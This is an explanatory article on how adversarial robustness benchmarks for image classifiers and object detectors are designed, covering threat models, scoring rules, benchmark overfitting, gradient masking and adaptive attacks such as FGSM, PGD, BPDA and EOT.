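# How benchmark design shapes adversarial robustness research, and the risk of overfitting to benchmarks

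## What an adversarial robustness benchmark measures

Machine-learning models that do well on ordinary data often fail on inputs that someone has altered to make them fail. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs on such inputs. Researchers study both the attacks that produce these inputs and the defences against them. A benchmark is a shared test that specifies a task, limits on the attacker and a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their defences. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, and object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give each box a label and a confidence score.

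### Adversarial examples and adversarial patches

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model produce a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced a famous one with the classifier GoogLeNet. They shifted every pixel value of a photograph by 0.007 on the model's internal scale, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Nobody could see the difference, but the label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes in reprinting the picture. The direction of each shift came from a one-line formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

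x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the cost function, which rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction that raises the cost for each pixel value, and the method moves every value by the same small amount ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small steps are enough. If the input has n values and the model's weights have average size m, the steps together shift the output by εmn, so the total effect grows with the size of the image even though each step stays at ε.

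An adversarial patch can be visible, but it is confined to one region of the image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labeled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker, they pasted a trial pattern into many training images at random positions, sizes and rotations, and adjusted it to raise the average probability of "toaster". The pattern therefore did not depend on any one scene, so an attacker can print it without knowing what else will be in the picture.

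### The parts of a benchmark

To turn attacks like these into a score, a benchmark's designers have to choose six things: the task and its data, the threat model, the attacks, the computing effort the attacks may use, the metric, and the rules for admitting a defence. Dong, Fu and colleagues state all six in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. The task is to label the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (a collection of very small pictures in ten classes) and 1,000 images from the larger ImageNet collection. The threat models limit the size of the change to the pixels. They ran 15 attack methods against 16 models and measured effort by the number of steps an attack takes or the number of queries it sends to the model. They plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries, because a defence whose accuracy reaches zero after 100 steps has resisted more than one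 whose accuracy reaches zero after 10. For a fair comparison, they admitted only models with public source code and trained weights.

Benchmarks for adversarial patches on object detectors involve more design choices. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers 11 defences, two attack goals, 13 patch attacks, 11 detectors and four metrics, with 94,000 patched images. Each of these choices affects the final score, but the threat model matters most because it defines what counts as an attack.

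### The threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that claiming a defence is robust without specifying a threat model is not scientific, because either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one would.

The attacker's goal may be any error (an untargeted attack) or a specific one, such as the label "toaster" (a targeted attack). An attacker of an object detector can also hide a real object, make the detector mislabel it, or make it report an object that does not exist. A surveillance camera missing an intruder is a different failure from a car braking for an imaginary obstacle, so *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) counts disappearances, hallucinations and misclassifications separately.

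Capability means the change an attacker is permitted to make. For digital attacks, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the distance between the original input and the altered one. Under the most common distance measure, the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For patches, the limit is on area and position. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of road signs, uses patches ranging from one of 10 by 10 inches to a pair of 10 by 20 inches. Anyone testing a defence must stay within the same limit to refute its designers' claim. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack that exceeds the stated budget may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not refute a claim that covers only attacks within that budget.

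An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model including its gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker does not. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who build their attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, those who can query the target and read its output probabilities, and those who see only the label it returns. Attacks can be much less successful without access to the target model. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) tested patches designed to make detectors report a chosen object, pasting them digitally into photographs. Patches made for the detector Faster R-CNN succeeded in 50% of cases on Faster R-CNN itself, but in 37% on another detector, RetinaNet, and 4% on a third, SSD. White-box testing is the stricter standard because robustness to white-box attackers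 implies robustness to black-box attackers under the same limits, but not the reverse.

For patches, benchmark designers must also choose the range of scenes in which a single pattern has to work. An attacker may compute a new patch for each image, use one patch for every object of a class (all stop signs, say), or use one universal patch for any image, like the toaster sticker. A patch that covers more scenes takes less work to deploy but is harder to make effective. Hingun and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector that they had hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images). With the same detector and patch size, patches made per class succeeded against 5.1% of the signs that the detector otherwise found, and patches made for each individual sign succeeded against 16.0%. They consider the per-class attacker more realistic, since a single sticker design would work for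 every sign of a type, but someone who wants to know the worst possible outcome needs the higher figure.

### True and measured robust accuracy

Once the threat model is fixed, the quantity of interest has an exact definition. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no permitted change causes an error. For a model f and N test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, let S(xᵢ) be the set of all permitted versions of xᵢ, including xᵢ itself. Then

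true robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over x′ in S(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if the model gets any permitted version of the input wrong. An input that the model gets wrong without an attack also scores 0, because leaving the input unchanged is permitted.

Nobody can compute this number by checking every permitted version of each image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under a budget of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions of a single image, a number with 3,780 digits. Benchmarks instead use a few attacks, each of which produces one or a few candidates from S(xᵢ). These attacks may miss a version that would fool the model, so measured robust accuracy can be higher than the true figure. It cannot be lower on the same inputs, provided that the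 attacks respect the budget, because a model that classifies every permitted version correctly also classifies the candidates correctly.

Measured accuracy sometimes far exceeds true robust accuracy. In CIFAR-10 tests by Dong and colleagues, PGD-AT and ADP both scored 56.0% under FGSM with a budget of 8/255. PGD-AT is a form of adversarial training, while ADP combines several models and encourages them to make different errors. Under BIM, which takes many smaller FGSM steps, PGD-AT kept 48.3% accuracy and ADP 12.2%. Under NATTACK, a black-box method that uses only output probabilities, the figures were 48.6% and 2.4%. On a benchmark that used only FGSM, the two defences would have looked equally robust. Even the lowest of these figures for each defence, 48.3% for PGD-AT and 2.4% for ADP, is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

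A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given input can fool the model. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but in 2019 provable methods guaranteed far less robustness than the best unproved defences appeared to have when attacked. They also note that a proof covers only the inputs for which it has been carried out.

### Scoring several attacks together

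Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify 30 of those 90, attack B makes it misclassify 25, and 15 images are in both groups. Accuracy is then 60% under A and 65% under B. Worst-case accuracy is lower than either figure, because an attacker who can run both attacks will use whichever works on each image. Together the attacks succeed on 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 images, so worst-case accuracy is 50%.

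Averaging accuracy over the images for each attack and then taking the lowest average gives 60%, whereas taking the worst result for each image and then averaging gives 50%. Only the second calculation, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, has the same form as the definition of true robust accuracy. It also avoids the common confusion that arises when one defence looks better under attack A and its rival looks better under attack B.

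Suppose a third attack, C, breaks 20 images. If all of them are among the 40 already broken, the worst-case figure stays at 50%, although accuracy under C alone is 70%. If five of them are new, the figure drops to 45%. Adding an attack can never raise the figure. A new attack, especially an adaptive one (designed against one particular defence), can therefore show that an old score was too high, while one that fails to lower the score adds only some confidence in it.

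The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a model's originally correct answers that become wrong under attack. In the example, it is 30/90 (33%) for A, 28% for B, and 40/90 (44%) for both combined. The denominator excludes images the model got wrong before the attack, so a poor model and a good one can have the same ASR but very different robust accuracy.

### Scoring attacks on object detectors

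For a classifier, right and wrong are plain enough. A detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a threshold below which to ignore them. A box must also lie in the right place. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together. Hingun and colleagues define ASR for hiding and mislabelling attacks as

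ASR = (signs detected without the patch and not detected with it) / (signs detected without the patch)

where a sign with the wrong label counts as not detected. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on the thresholds. Take four signs which the detector finds with confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45, and suppose that a patch lowers these to 0.60, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20.

| Confidence threshold | Detected without patch | Of these, lost with patch | ASR |
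|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The patch and the detector are the same in every row, yet published work uses different thresholds. Braunegg and colleagues count detections above 0.30, *Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* uses 0.5, and Hingun and colleagues pick the value that best balances missed and false detections on a validation set. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used 0.4 when they tested a patch that hides people from the detector YOLOv2. The patch lowered recall, the share of people found, from 100% to 26.46%. Recall started at 100% because the detector's own output on the clean images served as the correct answer. A control patch of random noise lowered recall to 87.14%, so some of the loss came from just covering part of the person.

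Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a single confidence threshold. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes varying the threshold from zero to one, recording recall and precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) at each setting, and averaging the precision over the levels of recall. The result is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over object classes. Some versions, including the one Hingun and colleagues report alongside ASR, also average over IoU thresholds.

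AP has its own weakness, because it depends on the order in which the detector ranks its boxes and ignores the confidence values. If a patch halves every confidence, the order and AP stay the same, yet most of the objects may now fall below the deployed system's threshold. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) objects that AP can therefore stay the same when an attack has succeeded. AP can also make an attack look more damaging than success rates do. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) found this in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, when they photographed people in clothes printed with adversarial patterns. The detectors often still found the wearer but split the person into several fragmentary boxes, which AP penalises as false detections. Wu and colleagues reported both measures because success rates are easy to interpret but require a hand-picked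 threshold, while AP averages over all thresholds. *ARMOR* (2026), on hiding cars from aerial detectors, reports AP together with the detector's average confidence in the real objects, which needs no threshold and falls when all the confidences drop uniformly.

### Why the test inputs depend on the model

An ordinary benchmark tests every model on the same fixed set of inputs, none of which are designed to mislead it. Its score is an average, which a few hundred or a few thousand random samples can estimate well, but those samples provide almost no information about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker would search for it deliberately.

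In a white-box robustness benchmark, the attack searches for adversarial images separately for each model, so two defences on the same leaderboard are tested on different images computed from the same originals. The score therefore depends on both the model and the attack. A high score may mean that few adversarial images exist or that the attack was bad at finding them for this particular model, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

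Some robustness benchmarks instead use a fixed set of adversarial images. The APRICOT dataset of Braunegg and colleagues consists of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, all made in advance for three detectors. For any other detector, the photographs are a black-box test because nobody computed the patches against it. Fixed photographs are easy to share and let every group repeat the test exactly, but the designers of a new defence can also study and tune against them. This can lead to benchmark overfitting, a gain in score that does not carry over to attacks outside the benchmark.

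## What it means to overfit to a robustness benchmark

Every benchmark leaves out most of what an attacker could do, so some gap between the measured score and performance elsewhere is normal. Suppose an old defence scores 50% on a benchmark and 40% under attacks that the benchmark leaves out. If a new defence scores 60% and 50%, the gap is still 10 points and the improvement is real. If it scores 60% and 41%, the gap has grown to 19 points, and 9 of the 10 points gained on the benchmark come from overfitting to it. The benchmark score is 60% in both cases, so only a measurement outside the benchmark can distinguish them.

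### Five things to overfit to

Researchers can overfit to the test images, the attack algorithm, the threat model, the metric, or the well-known defences on which they tune new attacks. Several examples below come from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up to compare defences for image classifiers under identical conditions. They test every entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

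Designers risk overfitting to the test images when they use test accuracy to choose between versions of a model. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) points out that this result relied on picking the checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of the model) that did best on the test set. To measure how much such a choice raises a model's score, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to pick a checkpoint of a different model. It scored 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there, so choosing with the test images gained only 0.2 percentage points.

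Overfitting to an attack algorithm can be far larger. One defence on the leaderboard, by Xiao and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that most of the drop late in the evaluation came from Square Attack, AutoAttack's only gradient-free component. They reran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. So 45 of the original 52.4 points depended on the attack used, whether or not the designers had tuned their model against the attacks in their own evaluation.

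*Auto-ART* (2026) illustrates overfitting to the threat model with ten leading entries on a CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all scored under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average when the attacker could also use other distance measures. This doesn't contradict the entries' claims, since they compete only under ℓ∞, but anyone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of general robustness will be badly misled.

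Even when the attacks are strong, robust accuracy can hide a weakness because it is an average over classes. A method can keep its score while doing worse on the classes that are hardest to protect. Croce and colleagues found that MART, another variant of adversarial training, had noticeably more uneven robust accuracy across classes than other methods with a similar average of around 57%. Scoring at a single strength causes a similar problem outside adversarial attacks. *CNS-Bench* (2025) adds snow, a painted style and other changes to pictures in gradually increasing amounts, and for some of these changes the ranking of the classifiers depends on the amount.

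Attacks can also overfit. Researchers usually test new attacks on the same two defences, TRADES and an earlier adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues, and Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already overfit to them. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the Madry model, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000. An attack that leads because it was tuned on one model may do worse than its rivals on a new defence, which then looks more robust than it is. To avoid this, the AttackBench framework in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) ranks attacks by their results on a range of architectures and robustness levels.

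### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

Benchmark overfitting concerns how well a score carries over to conditions outside the test. Adversarial training has two failure modes with similar names, but both appear in a single model's training curve, which plots accuracy or error against epochs (passes through the training data).

Robust overfitting is overfitting to the training images. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and clips the result back into the budget after each one. They cut the learning rate, the size of the training updates, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. On ImageNet, with a budget of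 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

A model with this failure scores lower on a benchmark, so the benchmark reveals it, but the failure can still distort comparisons between methods. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training at its best checkpoint, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and type of attack. Much of what had looked like an algorithmic improvement came from stopping training at a better time. Researchers have since looked for methods that don't depend on when training stops, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents one, BETA-AT, whose last checkpoint does about as well as its best.

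Catastrophic overfitting is overfitting to a weak training attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named it in *Fast is better than free* while studying adversarial training with FGSM, which needs much less computation than PGD because it takes only one step. In a run plotted in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021), accuracy under FGSM suddenly jumped on both training and test images around epoch 13, while accuracy under PGD collapsed. Wong and colleagues ended one such run with a model that classified 85.18% of images correctly when they were clean and 0.00% under PGD.

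They suspect that the training examples were too uniform. FGSM without a random starting point moves almost every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network becomes robust to these extreme changes but remains vulnerable to smaller ones. When they attacked collapsed models with PGD, the successful changes did tend to lie further inside the budget than usual. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli likewise found that after the collapse, a small FGSM step fooled the model more effectively than a full one. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this as gradient masking, in which the gradient is no longer useful to the attacker. The collapse is easy to detect with a different attack. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. The problem persists, and *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training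 as a baseline for judging whether newer fast methods overcome it.

On a benchmark that used only FGSM, the collapse at epoch 13 would look like a breakthrough. The collapse is a small-scale case of overfitting to the attack algorithm, except that it happens within one training run, without a designer choosing between versions of a defence.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Even if nobody tunes anything, the best score in a long table will probably be too high. Suppose 40 groups submit defences that are all equally robust, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The chance that any one defence scores more than 6 points too high is about 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does so is about 60%. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of 40 lies on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so

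expected lead of the top defence = 2.16 × 3 ≈ 6.5 points.

With 100 equally good defences, the lead grows to 7.5 points. If the defences differ in true robustness, the winner is probably better than average, but its score is still too high. When true robustness also varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score overstates the winner's robustness by about 4.6 points on average.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) illustrates this kind of selection with coins. If you flip many fair coins ten times each and keep only those that land heads every time, you will keep about one in a thousand. Their records so far are identical to those of coins that always land heads, so only more flips can tell the two kinds apart.

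A standard deviation of 3 points is more than the choice of test images usually produces. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which is a typical number. For a model with 50% robust accuracy, scores on random samples of that size have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If 40 equally robust defences were each tested on a separate sample, the best would score about 3.4 points above the average. With 10,000 images per sample, that gap would be about 1.1 points. It would be smaller still if all the groups used the same images, because an unusually hard sample would lower everyone's score together.

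Much larger errors can come from attacks that miss. For a given defence,

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + sampling error + attack misses,

where true robust accuracy refers to all images of the kind in question, and attack misses are the share of test images that the attacks failed to break although some permitted change would have worked. Sampling error can be positive or negative, but attack misses can only raise the score. For the Xiao model they accounted for at least 45 points of the original figure. A ranking by measured accuracy therefore favours defences on which the attacks miss a lot. Fresh images would correct the sampling error, just as more flips expose the fair coins, but running the same attacks on fresh images would reproduce most of the misses.

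Tuning makes overfitting worse. A designer who tries 40 settings of one defence and reports the best has already selected for a high score before the defence is compared with any other group's. The designer can also see which attack succeeded most and change the defence until that attack stops working. Even a designer acting in good faith, who keeps every change that raises the score, will over months of work collect some changes that make the model more robust and others that only make the benchmark's attacks fail.

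This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies especially strongly here because making attacks fail can be much easier than making a model robust. For this reason, Croce and colleagues exclude models from their leaderboard if they have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop for each input. In their view, unless such defences come with a proof, they often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust.

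### What happened when researchers rebuilt the test sets

Image classification could be expected to have overfit badly to its benchmarks, because by 2019 researchers had been competing on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and many had tuned their models directly on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection the originals came from. An earlier paper on the project, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), explains that the detailed labels in Tiny Images made it possible to keep differences between the old and new sets small. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the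 originals, and hired crowdworkers to check the labels.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first, and the best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third. The new accuracies closely followed a straight line:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points
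- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A five-point gain on the old CIFAR-10 images went with a gain of about 8.5 points on the new ones. If the later models' gains had come from tuning on the old images, they would have been smaller on the new ones, and the slopes would have been below 1.

Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts: adaptation to the old test images, a difference between the old and new kinds of image, and random sampling error. Sampling error was about one point at most, and the slopes were evidence against adaptation, so they attribute the drop mainly to the difference in images. They moved average ImageNet accuracy by 14 points by changing only how often crowdworkers had to agree that an image matched its label. The models scored 2 points higher on the images with the most agreement than on the original set.

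Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the ImageNet accuracy drop to selection on noisy measurements. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of crowdworkers who accepted the label, but they had asked only about ten people per image. The Flickr candidates were on average less clear than ImageNet pictures, so a high acceptance rate was more likely to be due to chance for a candidate than for an ImageNet picture. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each image, average acceptance was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained. Reuse of the test images can therefore explain little of the drop, although Recht and colleagues could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

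Model rankings are more stable under some changes of images than others. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports clear linear trends between accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on two reproductions of it, but no linear trend for several synthetic corruptions. Croce and colleagues tested robust accuracy by attacking their leaderboard models on Recht's new CIFAR-10 images and on other variants of the dataset. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original images also tended to have higher robust accuracy on these. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *OODRobustBench* that this evidence is too narrow to be reliable because it covers only 39 models with similar architectures and three kinds of shift. They studied 706 models under many more shifts and found an almost perfect linear trend.

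### Why this does not vindicate reused attacks

The argument that image benchmarks remain reliable after years of reuse depends on several premises that are much weaker for attacks, so we can't assume the same of robustness benchmarks.

Recht and colleagues could draw new images from the same source as the old ones, independently of the models under test, so a model that had adapted to the old images would have lost its advantage on the new ones. Attacks have no comparable source, because an attacker looks for a method that works against the defence at hand rather than picking one at random. A tester can write a new attack, but if it follows gradients much as the old ones do, it may fail for the same reasons.

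The argument also assumes that each test item has little effect on the score. One image in a set of 10,000 can change accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so a designer would have to adapt to hundreds of images to gain a few points. But an attack is applied to every image, so a single trick that makes the attack fail can raise the whole score, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

Researchers also learn little about the test images from a score. Recht and colleagues suggest that this may have protected the old test sets, because a test set can remain useful after many evaluations if people have only limited contact with it. However, the code of a standard attack is public, so a designer can read exactly how it determines its steps and when it stops, and can build a defence around this.

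Recht and colleagues suggest that similarity among the competing models may also have protected against overfitting. Researchers trained the models by similar methods on the same data, and the models shared many of their errors, so there may have been few ways for one to do well on the old images and badly on new ones. Designers of defences have more freedom, because they can add filters, randomness or extra processing steps whose only effect is to disrupt an attack. The entry rules of Croce and colleagues restore some uniformity, but the Xiao model satisfied them and still scored 18.5% under AutoAttack when its true robust accuracy was at most 7.4%.

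Finally, rankings held in the replication studies, but they often change under new attacks. In tests by Dong and colleagues, for instance, PGD-AT and ADP were level under FGSM but far apart under NATTACK. The replication studies are therefore good evidence that researchers can keep using the CIFAR-10 pictures, but they provide no reason to trust a defence that has been tested only against the attacks its designers expected.

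### Two hard cases

Training on a benchmark's own attacks sometimes produces real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with FGSM from a random starting point and tested them with a much stronger attack, PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. With an FGSM step of 10/255, robust accuracy was 46.06%, about as good as earlier results from training with PGD. They also trained a small network for handwritten digits this way and computed its exact robust accuracy under a perturbation budget of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). It was 96.8%, compared with 97.53% when measured with PGD, so adversarial examples that PGD missed could account for at most about 0.7 points of the measured score.

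*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that training on a benchmark's attack can lead to overfitting to specific types of attack. It does not necessarily do so, and each case has to be tested. When Wong and colleagues raised the FGSM step from 10/255 to 16/255 and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged, robust accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. Both models had been trained on FGSM, so the difference between them showed only when they were tested with a different attack. The strongest evidence comes from held-out attacks, which the designers have never seen.

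A specialised defence may fail outside the benchmark and still be the right choice. For example, a company that checks uploaded images might automatically reject any file that differs from a stored original by more than 8/255 in any pixel value. A defence that works only within this limit would do badly on a broader benchmark, but that would not matter to the company, because attackers cannot exceed the limit. By the standard of Carlini and colleagues, a claim of robustness within the limit would be true, and calling the defence overfitted would be a mistake.

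Suppose instead that there is no such limit, but every attacker so far has used the same free program. A defence tuned to that program would also stop all the attacks the company has seen. This protection is much less secure, because an attacker who fails can switch to another program. A match between benchmark and attacker is reliable if something outside the attacker's control enforces it, and for most published defences nobody has shown that anything does. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is a poor model of a real attacker, because it alters images so strongly that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. Croce and colleagues caution that a good result on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in real use.

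## Fixed attack suites and attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed attack suite measures robustness only as well as it finds a model's errors. Most strong attacks on image classifiers find errors by following gradients, and many defences have scored well by making the gradients useless.

### How a defence can stop a gradient attack

An attack can't search for errors directly. A model's answer is either right or wrong, which gives no hint whether a small change has brought an error closer. The attack therefore maximises the loss (the cost function in the FGSM formula), which changes gradually. Written as a formula, each step of PGD is:

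xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the altered image after k steps, L the loss, η the step size, and P the clipping back into the perturbation budget. The attack uses only the gradient at the current image, so it can fail if the loss is flat there, if the gradient is wrong, or if the gradient changes each time it is measured. These failures can occur even when adversarial images are common. A defence that makes gradient attacks fail although adversarial images exist is said to cause gradient masking.

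Rescaling a classifier's scores can be enough to flatten its gradients. For example, a classifier might give three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, weights each wrong class by its probability, and these probabilities are large enough for an attack to use the gradient. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change their order, so it makes the same decision on every image and has the same adversarial examples. But the second class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

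Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. A gradient attack with the cross-entropy loss reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. The same kind of attack with a loss unaffected by scale reduced it to 41.16%. Atzmon and colleagues had already reported a similar figure, 43.17%, but anyone who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

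Rounding breaks the gradient in another way. If a defence rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, its output stays constant and then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defended model unchanged to see what it outputs, but replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If the step g barely changes the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can simply treat its slope as 1:

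∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at g(x)

The result is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps, but it still moves in a useful direction.

Some defences add noise to the image or resize it by a random amount, which gives the attacker a different gradient each time. An attack that uses one random draw finds a change that works for that draw and may fail on the next. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over K draws t₁, …, t_K:

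average gradient = (1/K) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x))

The choice of K can greatly affect measured robustness. When *DRIFT* (2025) raised K from 5 to 20 draws in attacks on a randomised defence, robust accuracy fell by 5.82 points under a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points under budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy still fell by 6.34 points between 10 and 20 draws, so even 20 may have been too few.

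A defence can also run an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it, for example to pull the image towards ones that look natural. This loop acts like an extremely deep network, so the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues avoid computing gradients through the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

Designers still use these effects deliberately. *MOAT* (2026) protects vision transformers, a type of image model, from attacks that slow them down. It is designed to make adaptive attacks harder and more computationally demanding by combining random resizing with steps that have no usable gradient. An attacker who averages 20 gradients needs about 20 times as much computation per step, which could deter someone with little computing power. But the harmful inputs still exist, so the defence only protects against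 attackers with limited computing power, and the threat model would have to state that limit.

### What adaptive attacks found in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that were said to have white-box robustness but had no proof of it. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers adapted attacks to each of these seven, within the threat model of the original paper, and broke six completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the six, and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only because flaws in its implementation interfered with an attack that would in theory have reduced it to 0%.

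The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. The model by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made about it.

They also listed signs that an attack has run into masking:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
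- Random guessing finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- An attack with no budget at all succeeds less than 100% of the time.

None of these signs should appear if the attack is working properly. For example, a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so it should never do worse. But a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs.

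The signs are also easy to read selectively. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), on a randomised defence, cites one of them as reassurance. The gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 81.81%, while a version of AutoAttack for randomised models lowered it to 76.63%, which is the expected order when gradients are informative. But adversarial images computed on a different network lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did, so a black-box attack beat a white-box one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* therefore accepts that a stronger adaptive attack might lower accuracy below 76.63%.

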